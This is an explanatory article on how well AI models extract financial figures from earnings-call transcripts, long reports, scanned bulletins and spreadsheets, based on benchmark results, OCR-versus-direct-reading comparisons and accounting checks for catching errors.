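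Context may help less with numbers than with names. In *OSynth*, lists of terms and other workplace documents mainly helped with names, but those documents contained few numbers. A press release contains many, so it could help more. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026), a test on oral histories, found that context did not measurably improve the overall word error rate, though that rate can hide an improvement in a few important words.

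A press release can also be wrong. In 2024, the ride-hailing company Lyft announced that it expected a profit margin to grow by 500 basis points (five percentage points), when the correct figure was 50. Aavang, Tjalk-Bøggild and colleagues (2026) report in *Effective Performance Measurement* that the error added more than 3 billion dollars to the company's value before a correction on the call reversed the rise. A speech recognition system that relied too heavily on the release could have transcribed the correct "50" as "500".

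### From a transcript to a financial record

The Lyft call would have been difficult even with a perfect transcript. An analyst asked about the 500 basis points on the slide and noted that the finance chief had said 50. The finance chief confirmed that it was 50 and called this a correction to the press release. To extract the right figure, a model had to treat 500 as a number the analyst doubted and her answer as authoritative.

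Aavang and colleagues tested how well language models extract performance figures from existing transcripts, so the test did not involve speech recognition. A finance expert marked 934 groups of figures and labels in ten calls by large American companies. According to a language model that graded the answers, Gemini 3 Pro found 45.5 per cent of them, and three open models found between 9 and 34 per cent.

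The scores were low partly because the models had to decide which figures mattered and what to call them, whereas an analyst who requests third-quarter revenue has already made that choice. The expert also missed some figures. When the team checked 100 of Gemini's extra results, 26 were valid and the other 74 were unwanted or incorrect.

The team then combined the results of the three open models and kept only measures that appeared in at least four quarters. Human evaluators accepted 478 of 600 results (79.7 per cent). They were not finance experts, and they agreed on only 69 per cent of the cases that more than one of them reviewed. The four-quarter requirement also favours measures that companies report regularly, such as Apple's iPhone revenue, for which every value matched the company's filings.

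The combined system had particular trouble with reporting periods. It assigned a figure to the current quarter unless the model had extracted an explicit reference to another period. If Tarnbrook's finance chief compared revenue with "one point three billion this time last year" and the model missed the last four words, the system would record 1.3 billion as the current quarter's revenue.

In one real earnings call, Boeing's chief executive mentioned a target of 10 billion dollars in free cash flow for 2025 and 2026. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemma-3 linked the amount to those years. Qwen3 mixed the target with the company's guidance for the current year, and Llama-3.3 did not connect the amount to cash flow. A user can reduce the risk of such errors by asking for the full sentence around each figure and recording whether the figure is a result, a forecast or a comparison.

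### Why predicting a surprise is a different test

*FinCall-Surprise* provides the transcript, audio and slides for 2,688 calls from 2019 to 2021. Models must predict whether the company's next reported earnings per share, about three months later, will be clearly above or below analysts' forecasts. The answer is not in the transcript, audio or slides, and a model can guess it without reading any figures.

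Guessing works well because about 85 per cent of the surprises were positive. The study therefore also reports macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for positive and negative surprises and gives the two equal weight. The Qwen2.5 results show why this matters:

| Method | Input | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14B | Transcript | 80% | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | Transcript and three slides | 82% | 0.48 |
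| Qwen2.5-Omni, 7B | Audio | 84% | 0.47 |
| Always answer "positive" | None | 85% | 0.46 |

According to the study, the rising accuracy is a sign that slides and audio can add useful information. But macro-F1 falls at the same time, and both measures move towards the scores a model would get by always answering "positive". The models may simply have given that answer more often. None of the 26 models was more accurate than always answering "positive" would be, and the best macro-F1 was 0.53.

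The design also makes it hard to isolate the effect of each source. Transcripts, audio and slides went to different models. The slide input was three random pages from presentations that averaged 27 pages, so it often left out the most useful page. The audio replaced the transcript rather than adding to it, and the team shortened about a fifth of the transcripts to fit the smaller models. The results are therefore weak evidence on whether audio or slides help even with prediction.

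### Human transcript, automatic transcript or recording

For extraction, the choice of source affects more than the number. Suppose Tarnbrook's finance chief says: "Adjusted profit was sixty, sorry, fifty-one million." Even if nobody mishears a word, each source preserves different information:

| Source | Figure | Who spoke | Correction and tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited human transcript | 51 million | Usually named | Both lost |
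| Word-for-word automatic transcript | "sixty, sorry, fifty-one million" | Often only a speaker number | Correction kept, tone lost |
| Cleaned-up automatic transcript | 51 million | Often only a speaker number | Both lost |
| Recording | As spoken | Recognisable only by voice or introduction | Both kept |

Human transcripts are convenient because they usually name the speakers, but they can have gaps and errors. The Earnings-22 transcripts that Durmus and colleagues corrected had "inaudible" in place of several names, and one gave the finance chief's title as "CSO" instead of "CFO". Transcribers also follow different rules. According to Srivastav and colleagues, the reference transcripts of Earnings-21 and Earnings-22 include hesitations, but those of SPGISpeech, another collection of financial calls, do not.

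Automatic systems differ in the same way. Google's *Intelligent transcription with Gemini 3.5 Transcribe* describes a feature that removes filler words and resolves self-corrections, such as a speaker changing "Tuesday" to "Wednesday". A later model is then less likely to extract the abandoned 60 million. But the feature also hides the finance chief's hesitation, and if it resolves the correction wrongly, readers can't tell from the transcript.

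When people talk at once, Mistral's system typically transcribes only one of them, so an analyst's interruption could leave the finance chief's figure out of the transcript. Speaker labels can also be wrong, which matters when an analyst suggests a figure and an executive rejects it. In *OSynth*, one system assigned a task to an invented person until the researchers added a tool that recognised the participants' voices.

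Giving the recording directly to a multimodal model avoids these losses, but the model may recognize the words less accurately. *AHELM* (2025) compared 14 audio models with three simple combinations of a speech recognition system and GPT-4o. The best combination ranked sixth of the 17, even though GPT-4o received only text. The dedicated recognition systems were more accurate than the audio models and less affected by noise. Gemini's results on earnings calls suggest that this gap has since become small for the best models.

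Giving the model audio directly also makes its answers harder to check. If it returns only "51 million", a reviewer has to search an hour of audio for the statement. With a timestamped transcript, the reviewer can go straight to 8 minutes 40 seconds and hear the correction and who made it.

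## Tests on long reports and large collections

To extract a figure from a long report or a folder of reports, a model must first pick the right document, find the page and choose between figures that look alike. It then reads the digits and does any calculation.

*FinMMDocR* includes a question about a research report on Chinese soybean imports. The report's text has forecasts of 10 million tons for April 2025 and 12 million for May. A chart on another page shows that Brazil has 71 per cent of the market, the United States 21 per cent and other countries 8 per cent. The model must calculate how much China would import from Brazil over the two months if tariffs reduced the American share by 60 per cent and Brazil gained all of the lost share.

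The American share falls from 21 to 8.4 per cent, so Brazil's rises by 12.6 points to 83.6 per cent. Of 22 million tons, that is 18.39 million. A single mistake at any step gives a different answer:

| Step | Possible mistake | Answer (million tons) |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 18.39 |
| Find the document | Opens an older report that forecast 11 million tons for May | 17.56 |
| Find the pages | Finds the April figure but not the one for May | 8.36 |
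| Choose the figure | Swaps the Brazilian and American shares | 13.99 |
| Read the figure | Reads 12 million as 13 million | 19.23 |
| Calculate | Reduces the American share to 60 per cent of its old level, not by 60 per cent | 17.47 |

### Long reports

The benchmark contains 1,200 such questions, half in Chinese and half in English, about 837 documents that average 50.8 pages. The models receive the relevant document for each question but must find the right pages themselves, and 65 per cent of the questions need more than one page. A solution takes 11 steps on average, 5.3 to extract figures and 5.7 to calculate with them. Answers must be within 0.2 per cent of the reference answer.

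OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest score, 58.0 per cent. A model can score this low even if it gets most steps right, because errors add up over the steps of a solution, as they do over the fields of a record. With 95 per cent accuracy per step and independent errors, 57 per cent of 11-step solutions would be right.

| Model, reading page images | All questions | Up to 4 figures to extract | 5 or more figures | Up to 30 pages | 31 or more pages |
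|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 58.0% | 63.9% | 51.5% | 57.0% | 59.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.0% | 40.7% | 32.9% | 42.0% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.4% | 32.9% | 21.2% | 26.4% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 26.4% | 6.9% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

All four models did worse when a question needed more figures, but only Claude did worse on longer documents. The number of figures needed therefore predicts errors better than the number of pages, although questions with many figures probably also need more calculation. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are out of date. For Claude and GPT-4o, the team merged pages and limited the images to 1,920 pixels on the long side, which may have made small print unreadable.

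The team examined 100 of o4-mini's failures. The model failed to find or extract information from the document in 78, chose a wrong formula or line of reasoning in 44, and misunderstood the task in 33. The categories overlap, so better extraction alone would not have corrected all 78 answers.

Software can first select the pages that most resemble the question and give the model only those. The team found that such systems often missed pages with intermediate values that the question did not name. For a question about Tarnbrook's return on equity, for example, a system might find a paragraph that uses the phrase but miss the balance sheet with the equity figure. Systems with several agents did worse than a simple page search, partly because later agents rarely checked what earlier ones passed on.

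### Questions that other models had failed

Models score much lower on some newer tests, partly because of how researchers chose the questions. *GDP.pdf* (Garre, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 100 questions that professionals in ten fields, including finance and insurance, had drawn from their own work. Each model received the original PDF and no tools. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 30.7 per cent, Claude Fable 5 passed 29.8 per cent, and three models passed only 2 per cent.

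The team kept a question only if at least two leading models had made a serious mistake on it. An invented example shows how much this filter can lower a score. Suppose professionals submit 900 ordinary questions and 100 hard ones, and each model answers 95 per cent of the ordinary questions and 30 per cent of the hard ones correctly, for an overall accuracy of 88.5 per cent. If three models try every question and fail independently, at least two of them will miss about 7 ordinary questions and 78 hard ones, which the researchers keep. A fourth model of the same ability would score about 35 per cent on that set.

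The real proportions are unknown, so the 30.7 per cent cannot be converted into a score on ordinary questions. Garre and colleagues caution that the pass rates do not describe professional document work in general. The scoring is also strict, because an answer passes only if it meets every criterion on an expert's list.

The most common failure was reading the wrong row, column or cell, especially in tables with merged cells or stacked headings. In financial documents, models took values from the neighbouring column or the wrong note, and they often mixed up the columns when a table continued on the next page. In a property valuation, every model in the first round treated three sale prices as doubtful because of the word "PENDING", which referred only to the registration date.

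Length was a poor guide to difficulty here too. Several of the hardest items were one-line questions about a single table or figure. The models often made mistakes when a footnote or amendment changed the meaning of a figure elsewhere. Some questions asked for information that the document did not contain, and most models made up an answer instead of pointing this out.

Models also struggle with large spreadsheets, where the figures are already machine-readable, so poor scans can't explain all of this. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) gave agents 70 workplace requests about complete workbooks with 2.18 million filled cells in total. Gemini 4 Argon did best, passing 38.3 per cent of attempts, and the median pass rate was 19.3 per cent. Many requests call for a complete list with no extra items, so a single omission is enough to fail.

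### A collection of 89,000 pages

In *OfficeQA Pro*, agents have to find the right issue of the US Treasury's bulletin as well as the right page. The bulletin was monthly from 1939 to 1982 and has been quarterly since then, and each issue has 100 to 200 pages. The issues from before 1996 are scans. Databricks removed any existing text layers from the files so that agents could not rely on OCR from an earlier conversion.

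Of the 133 questions, 11 per cent need three or more issues and 22 per cent need outside information such as an exchange rate. For 62 per cent, the agent must go beyond basic arithmetic. In March 2026, the leading agents scored as follows on exact answers:

| Agent | With the whole collection | With only the right pages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.1% | 54.9% |
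| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.1% | 39.1% |
| Average | 34.1% | 51.6% |

Supplying the right pages raised the average of 34.1 per cent by 17.5 points, about a quarter of the increase needed to reach 100 per cent. Finding the pages was therefore a substantial problem, but most of the failures remained even when the models had the right pages.

Many of those failures came from errors in converting the pages to text. Databricks attributes a failure rate of 40 to 50 per cent to errors such as misread numbers and misaligned tables. According to the company, all the agents relied on OCR programs and other tools instead of the model's own ability to read a page. The scores therefore measure those tools as well as the models, and they rose when Databricks supplied a better conversion. When the models received the right pages as images, GPT-5.4 did about 15 per cent worse on documents from the 1930s to the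 1970s than on later ones, while the other two models did about 5 per cent worse.

Newer models do better. The website Agentpedia reports a score of 57.9 per cent for Claude Fable 5 in a "vision-based evaluation" by Databricks. If "vision-based" means that the model read page images, the conditions differed from those in March, which may explain some of the improvement over Opus 4.6.

The questions also demand more precision than most extraction work. For one of them, an agent has to collect US individual income tax receipts for the 14 fiscal years from 1929 to 1942, fit a straight line through them, and give its slope and intercept to the nearest thousandth of a billion dollars. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists the July 1942 issue as the source. If the agent's figure for 1942 is too high by e billion dollars and everything else is correct, the usual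 formulas for a fitted line give:

change in slope = e / 35

change in intercept ≈ −55.2 × e

Misreading the 1942 figure by one million dollars (e = 0.001) barely changes the slope but shifts the intercept by 0.055, or 55 times the smallest unit that counts. The intercept is the line's value in the year 0, nearly two thousand years before the data begin, so small errors in the data can change it a lot. An agent could therefore fail the question by slightly misreading one of the 14 figures, even if it read the other 13 correctly.

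People find these questions hard too. Databricks gave 30 questions to three people who had helped create the benchmark, but assigned no one a question they had written or reviewed. The 30 questions came from a larger set that also includes 113 easier questions, which two earlier agents had both answered correctly.

| | Whole collection | Time per question | Right pages only | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
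| People | 34.6% | 31.4 minutes | 51.1% | 19.2 minutes |
| Agents | 50.0% | 15.4 minutes | 71.1% | 5.3 minutes |

The people had no trouble with the scans, but they mistyped digits, gave answers in the wrong unit and, most often, chose a figure slightly different from the one requested. The comparison used only 30 questions, so the exact gap is uncertain. Still, the agents' low scores on the main test are not evidence that a person working alone would do better.

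### Revised figures and near matches

Searching a collection can also turn up a figure that was correct when published but has since been replaced. The Treasury often publishes a preliminary estimate and revises it in later issues. For example, the September 2013 issue gives US liabilities to foreigners for March, May and June of that year, and the December issue gives different values for those months.

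Agents often stopped at the first plausible figure, despite instructions to use the latest revision. Forcing them to check for revisions made them search repeatedly, fill up their context and lose track of results they had already confirmed. When they ran out of steps, they used approximations instead.

Companies sometimes restate their figures. Suppose Tarnbrook originally reported revenue of $1,309.0 million for the third quarter of 2025, then changed it to $1,301.2 million after reclassifying some sales. An analyst would need the restated figure to calculate growth in 2026, but the original to study how investors reacted in 2025. A request should specify which version to extract, and the record should include both the date of the report and the period the figure covers.

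Similar definitions are just as easy to confuse. When Databricks asked about a federal debt ratio without providing any documents, the models used figures from another government office and the wrong definition of debt. Their answer was about 0.5 per cent off, so a test with a 1 per cent tolerance would have accepted it. People in the test made the same kind of mistake even when they had the right page, for example by using total public debt securities instead of total interest-bearing public debt.

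The search method can cause errors too. In vector search, software cuts each document into short passages, represents the meaning of each as a list of numbers, and returns the passages closest to the query. A passage from the middle of a long table may contain the right figure without its title, unit or year. Databricks compared this method with file search, in which the agent looks for exact words and reads the surrounding lines. Across three models working from converted text, the average scores were:

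| Search method | Average score |
|---|---|
| File search | 50.4% |
| Vector search | 37.1% |
| Vector search with the document's date, headings and table names added to each passage | 44.3% |
| File search and labelled vector search together | 50.1% |

Adding the labels recovered about half of the loss. For financial tables, a search tool that returns the whole table, including its heading and notes, should be safer than one that returns only the closest passage.

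### Research tasks and project files

Vals AI's *Finance Agent* tests models on the broader research work of a financial analyst. On 19 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 69.5 per cent, followed by Gemini 4 Neon with 68.6 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 with 67.9 per cent. Most of these tasks presumably involve extraction, since an analyst's conclusions rest on reported figures. But the leaderboard gives a single accuracy score for the whole task, so it is unclear how many of the models' failures were due to extraction.

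The scores are also surprisingly close. Meta's Muse Ember scored 63.8 per cent at a cost of six cents per test, while Fable 5.2 scored less than six points higher and cost 4.83 dollars, about 80 times as much. Many of the unsolved tasks may be difficult for all current models.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark* is narrower and consists of quantitative questions about spreadsheets and documents. The model Inkling 2 Small had the best score on a single attempt, at 71.3 per cent. GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent, answering 62.5 per cent of the questions correctly in all five attempts. If every question had a 71.3 per cent chance of success on each attempt, a model would answer only 18 per cent correctly five times in a row. GPT-6.2 Astra's much higher figure means that success depends mostly on the question and much less on luck. A user who reruns a difficult request will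 therefore often get another wrong answer.

In November 2026, Google DeepMind launched a test of complex visual files that covers ten industries, including finance. Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the leaders on the financial tasks. Fable 5.2's overall score of 57 per cent also covers other fields, such as construction and healthcare. The tasks require finished reports and spreadsheets as well as correct figures.

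AA-Briefcase has the messiest collection. Its agents work through simulated projects that last several weeks. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes nearly 2,000 files, including company documents, meeting transcripts, data exports, more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 chat messages. Some of these sources contradict each other, as in a real company. One of the four projects is about banking operations. The meetings come as transcripts, so the agents do not have to understand speech.

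In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest pass rate on the individual checks, but it met every requirement on only 3 per cent of the 91 tasks. On 31 tasks, no model passed more than half of the checks. These results are weak evidence about extraction alone, because a task can require a complete financial model or board presentation, and the checks also cover whether the agent followed instructions and reached the right conclusion.

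Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* ranks newer models highest, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 first. It uses Elo, a relative rating that combines the checks with comparisons of the models' analysis and presentation. Elo does not measure how many tasks a model completed without a mistake, so it is unclear how far the 3 per cent has risen.

In the June results, the stronger models passed about 55 per cent of the checks that needed only the prompt and about 40 per cent of those that needed five or more files. Checks that draw on many files may also be harder in other ways, so the number of files may not explain the whole drop. A user who already knows which file and page contain a figure can name them in the request so that the model doesn't have to search for it.

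## Direct reading compared with converting to text first

A user who knows which page contains a figure still has to choose between having the model read the page directly and converting it to text first. Critics of conversion point out that it adds a step and passes its mistakes on to the model. Several teams have tested both methods on the same documents and got conflicting results.

### Business documents as images and as text

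Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *OCR or Not?*, used about 1,000 multilingual supply-chain and finance documents from the software company SAP, where most of the team works. Each model received page images, text from SAP's own OCR engine, or both, and had to return a structured record. On the finance documents, the F1 scores were:

| Model | Image only | OCR text only | Image and OCR text |
|---|---|---|---|
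| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 73.3 | 69.5 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.2 | 69.6 | 71.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.3 | 72.6 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4o | 68.9 | 69.5 | 69.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 66.4 | 69.8 | 65.0 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 65.1 | 65.1 | 66.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.9 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| Pixtral Large | 57.4 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.4 | 68.2 | 69.1 |

The team concludes that powerful models may not need OCR. The table partly supports this. Adding OCR text to the image changed the scores of the top six models by at most 1.5 points, while it raised the scores of the other three by 5.6 to 12.7. But six of the nine models scored higher from text alone than from the image alone, and only two scored lower.

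The supply-chain documents make the case for images look stronger in the study's overall averages. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 87.3 on those documents from images and 78.4 from text, which gave it the best average of any model. The team then improved its prompt for images and reported that the new average was higher than the averages for both other inputs, but it had not tested those inputs with the improved prompt. On finance documents, the model scored 68.6 from images with the new prompt, still below its 69.8 from text with the old one.

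SAP's OCR engine is probably better than the ones many users have. The company reports that it is more than 90 per cent accurate and beats leading alternatives in internal tests. A weaker engine would presumably produce lower text scores. SAP had little reason to understate the value of its own engine, which makes the result for the strongest models more credible.

Scores around 70 do not mean that the models misread three figures in ten, because a model could lose marks for a correct reading. One model returned the item number "002" exactly as printed and lost the mark because the reference answer was "2".

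Shen and colleagues had language models sort the errors by cause. Images alone led to the fewest errors overall, but to more misread characters than inputs that included OCR text. The part number KL-840I became KL-8401, and in another part number an X became the Greek letter chi, which looks the same on screen but would not match in a database. The models had more trouble with layout when given OCR text. One returned a quantity of 12 from a neighbouring row instead of the correct 3. The sorting is approximate because a language model inferred the cause of each error.

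### Asking the model to transcribe first

A user without an OCR program can ask the model to transcribe the page and then answer from its own transcript. Van Sprang and colleagues tried this with the image questions in REST. GPT-5-mini improved on all four question sets, by 0.7 to 1.2 points, while DeepSeek-VL2-Small lost about 13 points on two of them. Other models improved on one set and got worse on another. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, for example, gained 9.1 points on word problems but lost 5.3 on equations.

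The comparison included only questions that the model had transcribed correctly in a separate test, so it provides little evidence about pages that are hard to read. A transcript by the same model is unlikely to help much on those pages. If the model's encoder misreads the 8 in Tarnbrook's liabilities as a 3, the transcript will probably contain a 3 too. A separate OCR program may make different mistakes.

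### Long scanned files

The largest gains from a conversion step appear in *A Multistage Extraction Pipeline for Long Scanned Financial Documents* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system tested at OCBC, a bank in Singapore. The test used know-your-customer files, which banks collect to verify customers and their income. The 120 scanned documents total about 3,000 pages in English, Indonesian and Chinese.

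The system works in four stages:

1. It crops empty borders, straightens the page and improves the contrast.
2. An OCR program transcribes every page.
3. For each field, the system ranks the pages by keywords, such as "net profit", and by similarity of meaning. It discards about 70 per cent of them.
4. A small multimodal model reads the remaining pages and returns the value, with a remark if something is ambiguous.

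The OCR text therefore serves largely to find the right pages, and the model can still see their layout. The team removed one part at a time and measured field accuracy. With the best combination, the OCR program PaddleOCR and the model MiniCPM-o-2.6, the results were:

| Version | Financial statements | Payslips | All fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 84.0% | 96.9% | 87.3% |
| Without the tailored prompt | 82.4% | 90.3% | 84.4% |
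| Without image clean-up | 62.8% | 94.9% | 71.0% |
| Without page selection | 51.9% | 96.4% | 63.3% |
| Direct reading of the whole file | 43.9% | 88.7% | 55.4% |

The full system beat direct reading by 32 points. Without page selection, the rest of the system added only 8 points, so most of the benefit came from giving the model fewer pages. Page selection made almost no difference for payslips, which have one to three pages. Someone who sends Tarnbrook's balance sheet as a single page is unlikely to gain anywhere near 32 points by running OCR first.

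Scan quality mattered as well. Image clean-up added 21 points on financial statements but only two on payslips, which the team describes as visually clean. Replacing PaddleOCR with EasyOCR, another OCR program, lowered the full system's accuracy from 87.3 to 75.2 per cent.

The gap would probably be smaller for a leading commercial model. Han and colleagues tested only open models small enough for one graphics card, and some direct runs failed because they ran out of memory. They also capped the number of input files, which may have kept some pages of long documents from the model. In *FinMMDocR*, by contrast, three of four commercial models did no worse on reports of more than 30 pages than on shorter ones.

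Even the best version got 97 of 762 fields wrong. Sometimes the OCR text was so poor that the system never selected the right page. In other cases, a company used "sales" or "income" for what the bank calls revenue. Indonesian statements caused scale errors because they give amounts in "ribuan" (thousands) or "juta" (millions).

### Old tables and better parsers

A parser is a program that converts pages to text and tries to preserve their structure, including tables. In *OfficeQA Pro*, Databricks reports that a parser it sells raised the agents' scores by 6 to 11 percentage points, an average relative gain of 16.1 per cent, when the agents already had the right pages. When they had to search the whole collection, the gain was 6 to 20 points.

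The agents that received PDFs also converted them to text, so neither result compares conversion with direct reading. GPT-5.4's agent mostly ran Tesseract, a free OCR program, page by page. The 16.1 per cent therefore shows the advantage of one conversion method over others.

Databricks also ran a test that comes closer to direct reading. Each model received the right pages in a single request, as PDFs without a text layer or as text from the parser:

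| Model | PDF pages | Parsed text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.1% | 65.4% | 8.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.1% | 57.1% | 21.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.6% | 56.4% | 3.8 points |

These models are much newer than those in SAP's test, yet all three did better when working from text. They misread the bulletins' nested tables and old print, which is likely one reason. Gemini's gain was small, though, at five of 133 questions.

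Image size may explain part of Claude's larger gain from conversion. Opus 4.6 predates the higher image size limit introduced with Claude 4.7, so small print would have been shrunk considerably before the model read it. If this explanation is right, newer Claude models should gain less from conversion.

Databricks has a commercial interest in the result, but its choice of questions worked against its parser. It removed every question that two earlier agents had both answered correctly using text from that parser, leaving only questions that at least one of them had failed to answer correctly.

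The company also compared three parsers, using one agent design with three models. Average scores were 50.4 per cent with its own parser, 38.4 per cent with the free program Docling and 31.1 per cent with a commercial product from unstructured.io. The 19-point gap between the best and worst parsers is larger than the average 11-point gain from parsed text in the single-request test. A user who replaces direct reading with a poor parser could easily get worse results.

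### Giving the model both

For digital PDFs, the main providers send the text layer along with the page image. For scans, a user can run OCR and include the text in the prompt with the image.

*Found but Not Read* (Xia, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on page images retrieved by a search system, with and without the text of those pages. OCR text raised accuracy by 13 to 16 points, and an exact text layer raised it by roughly twice as much. Within one model family, the gain was smaller for larger models but did not disappear. This fits SAP's finding that OCR text mainly helped the weaker models.

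The added text seems to help models find the relevant passage. When the team cropped the images to that passage, the models recovered most of the gain without any added text, so the models could already read the words. Drawing a box around the passage on the full page did not help. Cropping may also have enlarged the characters in the image the model received, in which case resolution would account for some of the improvement.

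Extracted text made no difference or made results worse when the answer was in a chart or figure. It also helped less when the search system had retrieved the wrong pages. The image is the better source for a chart of Tarnbrook's revenue, because OCR would return the axis labels but not the heights of the bars.

*Text, Pixels, or Both?* (2026) tests four models on two document collections, using text, images or both as input. Inputs that included images did better than text alone on both collections, especially on short, highly visual documents, although text was cheaper and faster. The study's OCR system was not among the best, so some of the gap may come from conversion errors. On about 19 to 25 per cent of questions, a model answered correctly from text but not from images, or the reverse. A simple program that chose the input from the words in the question scored 2.0 to 2.7 points higher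 than always using text. It also cut the median response time by 30 per cent compared with always using images.

An agent can use text and originals for different steps. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *StagedWorkspace*, tested this on the full Treasury collection. Their agent could search the parsed text, open the original files or do both:

| Model | Original files only | Parsed text only | Both |
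|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.6% | 58.6% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.6% | 54.9% | 63.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.7% | 53.8% | 57.8% |

All three models did best when given both the original files and the parsed text. The advantage over original files alone is statistically significant for each model, but the advantage over parsed text alone is significant only for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the benefit came from searching the text. Looking at the page helped less often, mainly on scans with complicated layouts. Four of the six authors are affiliated with the company Raycaster AI, and the parser's vendor, Reducto, supplied free credits.

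The agent's other software affected scores even more than the format did. Given only the original files, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55.6 per cent in this test and 18.1 per cent in Databricks' test, which used the same questions. That gap is several times larger than any difference between formats in the table. A firm comparing the two designs should keep everything else the same, including the search tools.

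### What each design costs

Conversion has an upfront cost, but the text can be reused. Databricks paid 178 dollars to parse all 89,000 pages with its own product, or 0.2 cents a page. The unstructured.io product cost 2,670 dollars, or 3 cents a page. For agents searching the whole collection, the cost and time per question were:

| Agent | Cost with PDFs | Cost with parsed text | Time with PDFs | Time with parsed text |
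|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | $1.79 | $1.26 | 13.1 min | 3.6 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $4.55 | $5.93 | 31.2 min | 5.3 min |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $6.21 | $1.61 | 26.4 min | 2.9 min |

If these costs exclude the parsing itself, parsing saves 53 cents a question with GPT-5.4, so the 178 dollars spent on it is recovered after about 340 questions. With Gemini, it is recovered after only about 40. Claude's agent became more expensive because it processed more text at each step, although it finished almost six times as fast.

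Converting a page to text first may save almost no money if the user needs the page only once, because reading it directly with a cheap model can cost about as much as converting it with a cheap parser. Shen and colleagues estimate that the models they tested cost between 0.1 and 5 cents a page, with GPT-4o at about 0.6 cents. They do not give separate costs for images and text, and prices have changed since.

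### Tracing an error to its source

Each design can introduce errors of its own, and each leaves different evidence for a reviewer:

| Design | Possible error | Tarnbrook example | Evidence besides the page and the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reading | Misread character | Liabilities of 6,113,200 instead of 6,118,200 | None |
| Conversion first | Value shifted to another column | Nine-month restructuring charge recorded under the wrong period | Converted text |
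| OCR to select pages, then reading the page | Right page never reaches the model | Equity left blank | OCR text and list of selected pages |
| Image and OCR text together | Model follows a mistake in the text | Liabilities of 6,113,200, although the image is legible | OCR text |

Converting a page to text first lets a reviewer trace an error to the OCR program or the model, if the system saves the text. Suppose the record gives Tarnbrook's liabilities as 6,113,200, but the reviewer sees 6,118,200 on the scan. If the saved text also has 6,113,200, the OCR program made the mistake, and a cleaner scan or a better program may prevent it next time. If the text has 6,118,200, the model changed the figure. With direct reading, the reviewer can still correct the number but has no intermediate text to check.

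A model given both a page image and its OCR text may not detect when they disagree. Pan and colleagues' test with blurred images suggests that an OCR mistake on a faded page could cause the model to misreport a figure that it would have read correctly from the image alone. Comparing the OCR text with a separate direct reading would reveal the conflict, provided the model reads the image before it is given the text.

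A mistake in saved text can also recur each time the text is used. Databricks shows a table from the February 1950 bulletin in which its parser got the spending figures for July 1941 and May 1942 wrong. Any agent that relies on that text will use the wrong figures until someone compares them with the scan and corrects the file.

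## Automatic checks on extracted figures

Software can run several checks without a person opening the source. It can compare a direct reading with OCR text, or test whether the figures add up, whether they resemble last year's, or whether the value appears on the page. The table shows three checks applied to wrong results for Tarnbrook. The comparison with last year flags any figure that has changed by more than half.

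| Wrong result | Assets = liabilities + equity | Comparison with last year | Search for the value in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liabilities of 6,178,200 | Flagged | Passes | Flagged if OCR reads the digit correctly |
| Whole balance sheet in single dollars | Passes | Flagged | Passes |
| Net profit of 48.3 million, not a loss | Passes | Flagged, as the correct figure would be | Passes if the search ignores brackets |
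| Revenue from 2025 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Adjusted profit recorded as net profit | Passes | Flagged, as the correct figure would be | Passes |
| Invented operating cash flow | Passes | Depends on last year's figure | Flagged |

### Accounting identities and column totals

A reconciliation check tests whether extracted figures satisfy an accounting relation or agree with another source. On Tarnbrook's balance sheet, in thousands of dollars, liabilities of 6,118,200 and equity of 3,294,500 add up to assets of 9,412,700. If the model misreads liabilities as 6,178,200, the sum is 9,472,700, and the check flags the $60 million gap.

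The size of the gap is a clue to the kind of error, though it does not identify the wrong figure. A gap of 60,000 fits a ten-thousands digit that is off by six, such as a 1 misread as a 7. Swapping two neighbouring digits always leaves a gap divisible by nine. Misreading liabilities of 6,118,200 as 6,181,200, for example, would leave a gap of 63,000, or 9 × 7,000.

Checking that assets equal liabilities plus equity won't catch an error that affects all three figures alike. They still balance if the model reads the whole table in single dollars instead of thousands, or takes all three from last year's column. The check also won't catch a misread revenue figure, because revenue isn't part of the equation. Nor will it catch an error in an illegible figure that the model worked out by subtraction, because that figure balances automatically. It is safer to have the model copy each figure as printed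 and let a program do the sum.

Checks on column totals need some tolerance for rounding. If a company rounds n items and their total separately, each figure can be off by up to half a unit, so the sum of the items can differ from the reported total by up to (n + 1)/2 units. A correct column of ten items can therefore differ from its total by five units, which is 0.5 million dollars in Tarnbrook's income statement.

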